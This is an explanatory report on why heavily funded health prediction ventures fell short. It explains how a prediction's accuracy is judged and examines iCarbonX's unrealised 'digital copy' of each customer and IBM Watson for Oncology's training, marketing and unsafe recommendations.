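# Why heavily funded personal health prediction ventures underdelivered

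## What the companies promised and how a health prediction is judged

Personal health prediction means using data about one person to estimate which illnesses that person has or will develop, or which treatment will suit them. Doctors have long made such predictions from a few routine facts. The Framingham risk score, for example, estimates a person's chance of heart disease from information such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and similar formulas exist for breast cancer and hip fractures. During the 2010s several companies proposed to collect nearly everything measurable about a customer, from the genome to the daily step count, and train software to predict illnesses from it. Investors and large technology firms put billions of dollars into the idea, but most of the best-known ventures fell far short of what they had announced.

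The biologist Leroy Hood, whose laboratory helped invent the automated DNA sequencer, gave one of the fullest accounts of the idea in *Systems Biology and P4 Medicine* (2013). He forecast that within ten years a "virtual cloud of billions of data points" would surround each patient, and that doctors would find and treat disturbances in healthy people long before symptoms appeared. He called this P4 medicine, for predictive, preventive, personalized and participatory, and expected it to cut the cost of care as well. He named finding the real signals in so much data as the major problem. Part of his evidence that it could work came from mice that his group infected with prions, which cause a brain disease that runs its course in about 22 weeks. He reported that 15 brain proteins in the blood revealed the disease eight weeks before any outward sign. This was about the easiest kind of test, because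 the mice were inbred and all caught the same disease on a known day.

Companies made the same pitch. IBM (2015) wrote that "The future of health is all about the individual" when it launched its Watson Health business, which offered personal advice based on fitness trackers, medical records and genomes. Wang Jun, founder of the Chinese company iCarbonX, went further in Asian Scientist's *Meet China's First Biotech Unicorn* (2016), saying, "Machine learning is probably the only way to understand life itself."

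### Why the money came when it did

Reading a genome had become cheap. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a US government body, estimated that a good draft of one person's genome cost about $14 million in 2006, just above $4,000 in mid-2015 and under $1,500 by late 2015. NHGRI dates the steepest fall from January 2008, when the sequencing centres it funds switched to a new generation of machines and costs began dropping much faster than Moore's Law, the doubling of computing power every two years. These figures cover producing the sequence but leave out most of the work of interpreting it, which a prediction company has to get right.

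In February 2011 IBM's question-answering computer, Watson, beat the two leading champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, finishing with $77,147 against their $24,000 and $21,600. According to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, the machine ran hundreds of algorithms on each clue, and its confidence score rose as more of them arrived at the same answer. IBM announced a medical version the day after the final. Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported that it could be ready in as little as 18 months, and that a doctor would put a question to it and receive an answer with a confidence score. The analogy was weak because many questions about a patient, unlike quiz clues, have no agreed and known answer on the day the doctor asks them.

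Deep learning, in which layered networks of simple computing units find patterns in large datasets, added to the confidence. *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis* (Keane and Topol, 2018) dates its big advances in image and speech recognition from 2012 and credits graphics chips, cloud computing and large labelled datasets. Wang told Asian Scientist that machine learning needs algorithms, computing power and big data, that the first two were nearly in place, and that iCarbonX would collect the missing health data. Much of the decade's investment makes sense only if data was the last missing ingredient. Wearable devices and cheap sequencing were making data easy to get, so on that assumption enough money would make prediction possible.

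Rock Health, a venture fund that tracks digital health, reported in its *2018 year end funding report* that investors had put nearly $8.1 billion into digital health start-ups in 2018 and over $30 billion since 2011. Those totals cover much besides prediction, so they reflect enthusiasm for the sector better than they measure investment in prediction. Rock Health concluded that the sector was not in a bubble, though it thought the cycle was near its peak. Sami Inkinen of Virta Health, one of the executives it consulted, complained that investors new to healthcare focused on product features when they should have looked at how patients fared.

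### Three products under one promise

Companies sold at least three different things as health prediction. Forecasting estimates the chance that a person who is well today will fall ill later. Detection looks for existing disease, such as a tumour on a scan or undiagnosed diabetes. Treatment recommendation chooses among therapies for a known illness. Statisticians routinely separate forecasting from detection. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a set of rules for reporting prediction studies, calls models of future events prognostic and models of present disease diagnostic. Sales talk mixed the three. In Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Wellness Startup Intends to Democratize Personalized Medicine* (2015), Hood, speaking for his start-up Arivale, described genetic risk estimates for 60 to 70 conditions, undiagnosed diabetes in a group of volunteers, and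 genes that show which foods will make a given person gain weight.

Each kind of product needs a different check. Researchers can compare a detection tool with a biopsy or an expert reading within days. A five-year forecast issued in 2015 could not be checked until 2020, but by Rock Health's count, the typical gap between a start-up's seed money and its next funding round had fallen to about 15 months by 2018. Researchers can get an answer sooner by running the model on old records of people whose outcomes are already known. But those records must contain the same measurements, and hardly anyone had years of multi-omics data (genes, proteins, metabolites and gut bacteria measured together) on large numbers of people. Treatment advice is even harder to check, because a patient receives one treatment and nobody sees how she would have done on the other. A fair check has to compare groups of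 similar patients, ideally ones whom researchers assigned to treatments at random.

### How to score a prediction

Suppose a company tests 1,000 people, 200 of whom are ill. The base rate, the share of a group that has or will get a condition, is 20%. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the ill people. Its specificity is 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the healthy people unflagged.

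| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Healthy | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 people whom the test flags, 160 are ill. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have or will get the condition, is 160 ÷ 240, or 67%. One flagged person in three is healthy, and 40 ill people go home with false reassurance. The general formula is:

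positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Here that gives 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. The company could also truthfully advertise the test as 88% accurate, since it sorts 880 of the 1,000 people correctly. But a test that flagged nobody would be 80% accurate in the same group, so a buyer can learn little from the accuracy figure alone.

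Sensitivity is the chance that an ill person gets a flag, and positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged person is ill. Doctors treating a patient usually want to know the positive predictive value, and according to *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, most clinicians misinterpret sensitivity and specificity. Positive predictive value also falls as an illness becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its positive predictive value is 82% where half the people are ill, but 19% where 5% are ill. A company that sells to people who feel well is working near the low end of that range. Sensitivity and specificity can also vary between populations, which *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*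 acknowledges but sets aside.

Most models give each person a score, and someone chooses a cut-off above which people are flagged. A lower cut-off catches more people who are ill but also flags more who are healthy. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all cut-offs as the chance that the model ranks a random ill person above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No fixed AUC counts as good. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide for researchers, that 0.8 may be high in a field with strong predictors and 0.6 may be high where prediction is harder.

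AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving everybody's estimated risk would leave it unchanged, even though every patient would receive a wrong number. That error would show up in calibration, the match between stated risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 of every 100 people with a stated risk of 10% fall ill. Riley and colleagues give two examples. A model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients, reached an AUC of 0.81 on 38,642 others. Its estimates were accurate up to about 15% but too high above 20%. Riley and colleagues argue that the model could still be useful, because treatment decisions are made at risks of around 5 to 10%, and a patient at very high risk gets the same care whether the true figure is 40% or 60%. The second model, which predicted breast cancer recurrence, was built on Dutch patients and tested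 on 686 German patients. It dangerously underestimated their risk, as 27% more of them relapsed within five years than predicted.

Treatment recommendations have no simple right answer to check against, so developers of treatment software often reported concordance, which is how often the system's recommendation matches the choice of a panel of doctors. High concordance shows that the software resembles the panel, but it does not measure whether patients did better. A system with better judgement than the doctors would score worse than one that copied them. Riley and colleagues, like many statisticians, also use "concordance statistic" as a name for AUC, which is an unrelated measure.

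All of these numbers depend on whose data produced them. Developers normally begin with internal validation, testing the model on patients held back from the population used to build it. External validation means testing the finished model, without refitting it, on patients from a different place or time. Riley and colleagues distinguish a check in a similar population, which shows that the result was not a fluke, from a check in a deliberately different one, which shows whether the model transfers, meaning that it stays accurate in places, populations or uses other than those it was built on. The guide concludes that "a model is never completely validated". The usual threat to transfer is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Even a large and careful dataset can hide such a difference. UK Biobank, which health researchers often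 use, recruited people aged 40 to 69, so a good result there does not show how well a model would work for a patient of 30 or 80. Medical care also improves over the years, so a model that was well calibrated on last decade's patients can overstate the risks of this decade's.

### The ladder of evidence

A model can pass all these checks and still benefit no one, because doctors may ignore its output or act on it in ways that do not help. Researchers in medical imaging have therefore graded their tools on a scale that runs from technical feasibility up to patients' health and cost to society. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) uses a six-level version that dates from 1991. A shorter scale is enough for prediction companies, provided it separates accuracy on a company's own data from accuracy on other data, which the imaging scale does not do.

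| Rung | What researchers measure | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the company's own data | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC or concordance on patients like those behind the model | Whether the model works elsewhere |
| Accuracy elsewhere | The same figures, with calibration, on patients from other places or times | Whether anybody acts on the output |
| Changed decisions | Diagnoses, referrals and treatments with and without the tool | Whether patients gain from the change |
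| Better health | Survival, illness or quality of life, ideally in a randomised trial | Whether the gain justifies the cost |

A health prediction can be judged by whether it changes what clinicians do or record (a process measure) or by whether patients' health improves (a patient outcome). *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes a randomised trial in which doctors who had software to read heart tracings newly diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for doctors without it. More diagnoses should lead to more treatment and then to longer lives, but each of those links needs its own evidence.

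Medicine had already run into trouble by skipping stages of evaluation. In 1998, US regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. By 2008, according to Keane and Topol, clinics were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Insurers paid extra for it, but a large study later found that it did not improve diagnostic accuracy and might lead to missed cancers. Keane and Topol call the gap between a sound algorithm and any meaningful use of it the "AI Chasm".

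Keane and Topol mainly discuss a more careful product, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, which US regulators cleared in 2018. Its developers tested it on new patients at ten primary care sites. They agreed with the regulator beforehand on a target of at least 85% sensitivity for the primary endpoint, the result chosen in advance to judge a trial's success. The system reached 87.2%, but the margin of error ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, which included values below the target. Earlier studies of other algorithms on stored images had reported AUCs as high as 0.99, and Keane and Topol expected results on new patients to be lower. The trial measured only accuracy, so a different study was needed to find out whether patients kept more of their sight.

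Most radiology AI products certified in Europe in 2023 had no peer-reviewed evidence about decisions, patients' health or costs. Antonissen and colleagues looked for studies of 173 of these products. They found none for 34% and nothing beyond feasibility or accuracy for another 35%. The remaining 31% had some such evidence, up from 18% of the products on the market in 2020. Of the 421 papers the team added since the 2020 count, 45% were independent of the vendor and about one in ten used data from more than one country.

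## What iCarbonX promised and what it delivered

iCarbonX, which Wang Jun founded in Shenzhen in October 2015, was a direct bet that data was the last missing ingredient. Wang had co-founded BGI, the institute that carried out China's part of the Human Genome Project, and had run it for 16 years. According to MIT Technology Review's *Can AI Keep You Healthy?* (2017), he left because he was frustrated by how little DNA alone reveals about most people's health. Wang (2017), in *How digital DNA could help you make better health choices*, a TED talk, used diabetes to make the point. He said that the disease had gone from 0.67% of Chinese adults to 11% in 30 years, and that genes cannot change so much in one generation. Diet, surroundings and habits had to matter too, so iCarbonX would measure them along with the genome.

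### A digital copy of each customer

"I'm trying to build a crystal ball," Wang said in Saudi Gazette's *Chinese Startup Wants to Predict Your Health With a Digital DNA Avatar* (2016), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. He planned to combine saliva, proteins and DNA with data on air quality, exercise and diet, and to recommend wellness programmes, foods and possibly prescription drugs. In China Money Network's *Alpha Unicorn iCarbonX Eyes 800M WeChat Users* (January 2017), he said more specifically that his digital copy would let him "see how my body will react to a cup of coffee", or to a drug or daily exercise. The basic product would cost at least US$30 and advanced versions much more. He also said iCarbonX was developing a product for WeChat, his main investor Tencent's messaging app, which had over 800 million active users.

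The $30 product cannot have been the full digital copy, because in the TED talk Wang put the cost of digitizing one person at about $1 million and said it had to fall to $100. He expected the idea to become reality in "three to five years", or between 2020 and 2022.

Wang also explained in the talk how the copy was meant to work. Software would take in everything measurable about a person and learn how their body responds to different choices. It could then test several options on the copy, and the customer would pick the best. But one person cannot try enough options to teach the software much. Wang estimated that finding his own ideal breakfast would take two weeks of controlled experiments. He proposed pooling everyone's data, since billions of people already live in different ways and each life is a sort of experiment.

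This part of the scheme was seriously flawed because people who run marathons differ from people who don't in age, income, diet and prior health, so comparing the two groups does not show what a marathon would do to a particular customer. More data of the same kind would not fix this. To predict the effect of a choice, researchers usually need trials that assign the choice at random, or strong assumptions about why people choose as they do.

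Wang's evidence came mostly from his own case. His digital copy showed a high genetic risk of gout, and his uric acid, the substance that causes gout, was double the normal range. The software searched medical books and suggested burdock tea. He drank it for three months and his uric acid returned to normal. Wang admitted that he had been lucky and that the tea might not work for his audience. But a routine blood test can measure uric acid without a digital copy, and an unusually high reading tends to come down somewhat by the next test whatever the patient does. With one patient and no comparison, nobody can tell what the tea contributed.

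He also described a seven-day fast that he undertook with six partners while the company measured them. When one partner drank a cup of coffee at night, the team detected it from the data. That was an impressive feat of measurement, but Wang was selling prediction, and a customer would want to know how their body would react to coffee before drinking it.

### The alliance and Meum

Wang set out to buy into companies that had the technology and patients iCarbonX lacked. In January 2017 iCarbonX announced a Digital Life Alliance of seven companies. SomaLogic, in Colorado, measured proteins in the blood. HealthTell, in California, profiled the immune system. AOBiome sold bacteria to spray on the skin, GALT made tools for isolating microbes, and Robustnique, a Chinese firm, made enzymes and cosmetics. PatientsLikeMe, in Massachusetts, ran an online network where more than 500,000 people had recorded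 their experience of illness. Imagu, in Israel, wrote software for interpreting medical images. iCarbonX had acquired Imagu in 2016, so only six of the seven were outside partners.

HealthTell, one of iCarbonX's partners, put a dense array of peptides, which are short fragments of protein, on a chip and exposed it to a drop of blood. Antibodies in the blood stick to some peptides more than others, and the resulting pattern reflects the state of the person's immune system. Some diseases provoke an immune response early, so the pattern might reveal them before symptoms appear. ASU News' *Diagnostics goes digital with technology conceived at ASU* (2017) reported that the research behind the method had appeared in *Nature Communications* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Those papers supported HealthTell's way of measuring blood, but nobody had yet shown that combining it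 with data on genomes, microbes and step counts would produce a health forecast.

On the day it announced the alliance, iCarbonX also launched Meum, a "digital health management system", in China. It promised each user an online profile that would cover "potential disease onset and trajectory" and show how conditions and actions might affect future health. Fierce Biotech's *Ex-BGI CEO’s unicorn unveils health management platform* noted that the company talked about more modest early uses, such as skincare, exercise and weight management, and expected scepticism about the jump from these to predicting disease. In mid-2016 Wang had planned to start a tailored skincare service by the end of the year, but in January 2017 iCarbonX still described the alliance's first customized applications, from AOBiome, as forthcoming.

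The forecasting software was further behind. Nine months after the Meum launch, MIT Technology Review reported that engineers from Imagu and iCarbonX were still working on the "virtual health brain" that would interpret each customer's data. Wang told the magazine that everything he wanted would take many years and that he did not yet have a clear business plan. He hoped to enrol at least a million people within five years. Eric Schadt, a computational biologist who had started a health data company, thought that finding meaningful signals for common diseases might take as many as 10 million. Hood, who four years earlier had forecast billions of data points around each patient, told the magazine that the claims for AI in healthcare were "very overblown". Both men had competing businesses, but Wang did not dispute that he needed a great many people, saying only that China had plenty.

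### How much money there was

Published totals for iCarbonX's funding range from $200 million to $600 million, partly because they include different things. The table also includes a funding round that PatientsLikeMe (2017), one of the partners, announced.

| Figure | Who gave it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million raised, April 2016 | Wang, in the Bloomberg story that Saudi Gazette reprinted | Two of the four investors |
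| Nearly $400 million put into the seven alliance companies, January 2017 | iCarbonX, which credited the "iCarbonX ecosystem" | Whose money it was |
| Over $100 million raised by PatientsLikeMe, January 2017 | PatientsLikeMe | How much came from iCarbonX and how much from Invus, an older investor |
| $600 million raised, by October 2017 | MIT Technology Review | Which investors, and when |

The $200 million is the best documented of the totals raised by iCarbonX itself. It has a date and two named investors: Tencent, the lead investor, and Vcanbio, a Shanghai-listed gene-testing and blood-banking firm. But the account came from Wang. Tencent's spokeswoman did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and nobody answered the phone at Vcanbio.

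iCarbonX could not have put nearly $400 million into partners nine months after raising $200 million unless it had raised much more without announcing it or other investors had bought some of the stakes. The word "ecosystem" would cover both cases. BioCentury's *iCarbonX names Digital Health Alliance members* (2017) reported that the company gave no details about the investors and did not respond to inquiries. SomaLogic also attributed its new investment to the "ecosystem". China Money Network and Fierce Biotech omitted the word and reported that iCarbonX had invested $400 million.

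MIT Technology Review listed stakes of $161 million in SomaLogic, over $100 million in PatientsLikeMe and $40 million in AOBiome. These add up to about three-quarters of the $400 million, so large sums probably reached the partners. But the PatientsLikeMe figure matches the whole funding round, including whatever Invus paid, so it overstates iCarbonX's share. The $600 million total may come from adding $200 million and $400 million. If so, it may count the same money twice, since iCarbonX presumably spent some of what it had raised on its partners. This is a guess, and Wang may have raised more than he announced. The $1 billion that iCarbonX reached six months after its founding was a valuation, meaning the price that investors' purchases implied for the whole company, not money it could spend.

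### The forced sale of PatientsLikeMe

Of iCarbonX's partners, PatientsLikeMe came closest to supplying the people Wang lacked, who were willing to give samples and describe their lives. In 2017 it began a research programme called DigitalMe with a pilot, in which it planned to follow volunteers over time and add biological measurements to what they reported about themselves. iCarbonX supplied the multi-omics analysis. iCarbonX took a minority stake and became the majority shareholder later that year, according to CNBC reporting cited by MedCity News. Wang and his chief investment officer joined the board.

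The US government then intervened through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks and can act after a deal has closed. According to National Law Review's *CFIUS Filing in Mitigation* (2019), which draws on press reports, PatientsLikeMe began receiving notices from CFIUS in 2018, and CNBC reported in April 2019 that CFIUS was forcing iCarbonX to sell its stake in the company. A co-founder of PatientsLikeMe later confirmed at an industry event that a sale had been the only solution. The company considered only American buyers because a foreign one would have prolonged the process.

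UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought the company that June. According to MedCity News (2019), the government was worried about foreign control of patients' data. Some members were just as unhappy with the new owner and said they would delete their accounts now that an insurer had their records.

iCarbonX also had to sell a second American holding, according to a Financial Times report of May 2019 summarized in Akin Gump's *Financial Times Quotes Christian Davis on Impact of Stronger CFIUS* (2019). The summary does not name the company. Sun and Owen (2020), in *Vendor Profile*, an analysts' note on iCarbonX, referred to forced sales of stakes in "several" US companies and judged that iCarbonX had to rethink its strategy. The exact number of forced sales beyond the well-documented one of PatientsLikeMe is therefore unclear.

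DigitalMe closed on 18 November 2019, five months after UnitedHealth's purchase. PatientsLikeMe's *DigitalMe* lists over 2,500 participants, while Alden Scientific, which acquired the programme in 2024, puts the number at over 2,700. Both figures are far below Wang's target of a million. If one participant in 100 had developed a particular illness during the two years, researchers would have had about 25 cases from which to learn its early signs, with hundreds of measurements on each person. A pilot of that size can test whether volunteers will post blood samples and fill in surveys, but it is far too small to train a general forecaster of disease.

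### iCarbonX in 2025

How much of the shortfall politics explains depends partly on what iCarbonX achieved in China, where CFIUS had no authority. Health Tech World's *How AI could predict your health from one drop of blood* (2025) reports that all of iCarbonX's offices and laboratories were in China. "We used to call ourselves a global company," Wang said, but geopolitics had forced the company to concentrate on local operations. He was considering laboratories in Hong Kong, Europe, the Middle East, Singapore or Australia.

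The project closest to the original promise was in Dongtai, Wang's home town in Jiangsu province, which has about a million people. iCarbonX was screening healthy residents there under the name "Digital Me". Wang did not say how many people had been screened, which illnesses the software forecast or what share of its forecasts had come true. The news site The Innovator credited iCarbonX with data on "millions of patients", a figure Wang did not give in 2017 or 2025.

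Wang said the Digital Me technology had taken ten years to develop, three to five years longer than he had forecast at TED. He called it a fusion of semiconductors, chemistry and biology, which sounds more like a device for measuring blood than a simulation of a person. He reported progress on cost, saying the company could now test a fingertip blood sample for DNA, RNA, proteins and antibodies for a few dollars. The company had not yet built the digital copy, but Wang said its goal was personal avatars, with diets, supplements and other measures targeted at each one. One step in that direction was an anti-ageing app that sorted users into molecular types of ageing and tried different measures on them.

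iCarbonX's more conventional products had advanced further. It had developed tests for autoimmune disease, allergies, infections and signs of cancer, and Wang said that some had approval in China or the CE mark, which a product needs for sale in the European Union. He was working to scale up a test for inflammatory bowel disease. The company also had four or five drugs in development, some with "promising" results from phase two, the stage at which researchers first look for a clear effect in patients. If these succeed, iCarbonX will have made something useful. But a test for an existing allergy is detection, and an antibody drug is not a prediction at all. An approval for either would not show that the company can forecast which healthy resident of Dongtai will fall ill.

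### No published test of a forecast

As of December 2026, searches of PubMed's open-access collection and the wider web found no paper that tests an iCarbonX model's forecast of disease in an individual, and no news of the company from 2026. A paper could still exist behind a paywall, in Chinese or under a partner's name. But Wang cited none in the 2025 interview, after ten years of work, though he had investors and foreign partners to win over and a good result would have been his best argument.

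iCarbonX's central promise is therefore undelivered and untested. That is different from a model that researchers have checked and found to fail. Without an AUC, a calibration curve or a positive predictive value, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has a poor forecaster, a decent one that it has kept to itself, or none.

Slow follow-up is a fair excuse for part of this gap, but not for the claim about a cup of coffee, which could have been tested in a few days. iCarbonX could have predicted how much each of 200 volunteers' heart rate and blood pressure would change after a cup, lodged the predictions with an outside laboratory, and then served the coffee. It could have compared the accuracy of its predictions with that of a forecast that gave everyone the average change.

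iCarbonX could run the harder test in Dongtai by recording a forecast for every resident it screens, leaving the model unchanged, and comparing the forecasts with medical records five years later. The model would need to predict better than a simple formula like the Framingham score. If the company recorded forecasts for the people it was screening in 2025, the first results would come in about 2030.

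## What IBM Watson Health promised and what it delivered

iCarbonX never released a forecast that outsiders could check. IBM put a product in front of doctors. Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients, and it was further along in clinical use than anything else in the Watson Health business. IBM began selling it in about 2014. By September 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it, so outsiders could learn a good deal about how it worked.

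IBM built Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York. When the partners announced the project in March 2012, the hospital promised an "outcome and evidence-based decision support system" for cancer doctors anywhere. The motive was sensible because, as the lung cancer specialist who led the system's training, Mark Kris, pointed out, 85% of cancer patients are treated outside specialist centres, and new findings can take years to reach their doctors.

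### How Watson for Oncology worked

A hospital could connect the software to its electronic records, which was expensive, or have someone type in each patient's details. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing and then clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". If the software extracted the details from doctors' notes, a clinician had to check them. The software then listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (options to consider) or red (not recommended), and attached journal articles about them.

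Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided which colour Watson gave each treatment. The fullest account is Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of an investigation that the medical news site STAT published in September 2017. STAT's reporters watched three of the hospital's specialists and five IBM engineers work out the advice for bladder cancer. The group discussed what to recommend when the cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The alternative was more chemotherapy, combined with radiation. "There's a lack of evidence," said Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation specialist, who did not see how to colour any treatment green without it. The group had to choose anyway, and did the same for many other scenarios.

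The doctors then trained the software on example cases, which by July 2017 numbered 635 for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) took these counts from IBM's slides, which also showed that one or two doctors had trained the software for each type of cancer. The cases were "synthetic", meaning that doctors and IBM engineers had invented the patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it had started with real patients' records, but that IBM found synthetic cases more suitable. The hospital explained that old records reflect old standards of care and show only the treatment each patient received.

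This is a fair reason for inventing cases to teach software what a few experts currently think, but not for inventing them to discover which treatments work. The training may still have included some real cases, since the bladder cancer team told STAT in 2017 that it would use them in later sessions. Even then, the software would have learned only which treatment the doctors preferred, because the training took no account of whether patients survived or outlived similar patients on another treatment. If a favoured treatment had worked badly, Watson would have kept recommending it until a doctor changed the entry.

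The journal articles attached to Watson's recommendations did not affect the ranking either. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and supported the recommendation with a study of patients whose cancer had. The software could not explain why it had chosen the drug.

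Updating the advice was also slow. Kris recalled that treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer changed within one week, after a conference presentation, and said that the software could not "turn around on a dime". After nearly six years of work, the software covered seven types of cancer.

Andrew Seidman, another of the trainers, freely admitted that Watson carried his hospital's bias, but he thought the experience behind it was the next best thing to randomised trials. Watson for Oncology was a reasonable way to get a second opinion from a famous hospital, mainly for places that had no specialists of their own. In Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, doctors at a hospital with no cancer specialists followed its suggestions nearly every time, according to a manager whose company was the hospital's majority owner. He gave no figures on how the patients fared. When specialists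 at Jupiter discussed a 73-year-old with lung cancer, Watson suggested a chemotherapy regimen they had already chosen.

### What IBM told its customers

IBM seldom described the product as a second opinion from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. The hospital's *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, a joint announcement with IBM and the insurer WellPoint in early 2013, said that Watson had taken in more than 600,000 pieces of medical evidence and two million pages from journals and clinical trials. It also said that Watson had "the power to sift through 1.5 million patient records", including patients' outcomes, and could offer treatment options within seconds. Most readers would conclude that the software based its advice on what had happened to 1.5 million people. The partners had written only that it could search the records, but they did nothing to prevent the misunderstanding.

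Similar statements continued for five years. An IBM web page dated February 2017 referred to "thousands of historical cases". In spring 2018 John Kelly, the senior vice president responsible for Watson, told an audience that it had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". When STAT asked Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, about the influence of a single hospital, she said, "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have." IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. That may be true, but STAT had asked about Watson for Oncology.

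Some buyers did not know whose advice Watson gave. The medical director of thoracic oncology at Jupiter told patients that Watson was "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group that used a version of the system, thought its database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

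### The MD Anderson project

In June 2012 IBM also signed a contract with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, to build another system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, with broader aims than the New York project. MD Anderson (2013) announced that it was using Watson "for its mission to eradicate cancer". The software was meant to match patients to clinical trials and compare people who had responded differently to the same therapy, so that researchers could look for the reasons. This would have required it to learn from patients' outcomes, which Watson for Oncology never did.

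Four years later there was no product. Goldberg and Ong put the total cost at $62.1 million in *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures*. IBM, whose first contract was for $2.4 million, received about $39 million of this, and the consulting firm PwC received between $21 million and $23 million, depending on the account.

The details come from a special review by the UT System Audit Office, the university system's internal auditor, dated 31 January 2017. According to CIO, a magazine for technology managers, MD Anderson extended the IBM contract 12 times. The project began with myelodysplastic syndrome, in which the bone marrow makes faulty blood cells, and the team later added five types of leukaemia and then lung cancer. In 2016 the hospital replaced its medical records software, ClinicStation, with Epic, and nobody adapted the Advisor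 to work with it. IBM ended its support on 1 September that year. By then the hospital had tried the Advisor only in internal pilots, never in ordinary care. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the agreement in force at the time, under which the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use".

The auditors were reviewing purchasing and wrote that their report should not be read as an opinion on what the system could do. Ars Technica, a technology news site, reported that the hospital had paid invoices whether or not it had received the services, and that some fees were just below the amount that required approval from the university's board. The hospital had also spent donations before they arrived, which left the project $11.59 million short. The audit is strong evidence of bad management but provides little evidence about the quality of Watson's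 advice.

IBM also said, in a statement printed in Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017), that the report had "assessed procurement practices, not the value or functionality" of the system. Two sentences later, IBM cited the same report as evidence of the system's value, because "Watson achieved 90% accuracy in lung cancer decision support". But the auditors had not measured this themselves. Cancer doctors at the hospital had told them that an internal pilot reached nearly 90%, and that the system needed "significant updating" before any further test. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* describes the figure as agreement with experts, which makes it a concordance rate. IBM did not say in its statement how many patients the pilot covered or who the experts were.

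Lynda Chin, who led the project until 2015, told Xconomy that it was "a success technically" and that the changing goals were normal for an experiment (*UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*). She may be right about the prototype. Koichi Takahashi, a leukaemia doctor at the hospital, told the *Washington Post* in 2015 that Watson was better than he was at pulling together a patient's history. But the software could do this in the old records system with the hospital's own doctors on hand, and the project stopped well before anyone could learn whether its advice helped.

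People close to the project gave different reasons for its end. The hospital's president, Ronald DePinho, who is married to Chin, wrote that he had paused it to develop "a more mature commercialization plan", although PwC's fee already covered a business plan. Chin told the *Wall Street Journal* that partner hospitals had shown little interest. She told STAT that the "showstopper" was data, because even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to reveal which kinds of patient respond to which drug. In his scathing commentary *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, Dinsmore objects that the team knew from the start that it had only one hospital's records, which is hard to answer. He thinks nobody wanted the product, but the evidence for that is thin, since it rests largely on Chin's remark about partner hospitals.

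### What IBM's own staff found

MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* (June 2017) attributed most of Watson's trouble to hype and bad management, arguing that most critics had not identified any particular flaw in the technology. That same month, Andrew Norden, a cancer doctor and Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, presented a much harsher assessment to the division's managers. STAT obtained parts of his slides and published them in July 2018.

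Norden described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson proposed chemotherapy plus the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries the strongest kind of US safety warning because it can cause fatal haemorrhage. Norden blamed the training, saying that nobody had used statistics to decide how many cases the software needed and that some of the hospital's preferences departed from the national guidelines most American cancer doctors consult. Norden also reported that a doctor at Jupiter had told IBM that Jupiter bought Watson "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases.

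Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the bleeding patient was part of IBM's system testing, not a real person. STAT found no mention of patient harm in the slides. The slides, as STAT reported them, also give no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often Watson made dangerous suggestions. Still, Norden called the recommendations "often inaccurate", and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate to his own employer.

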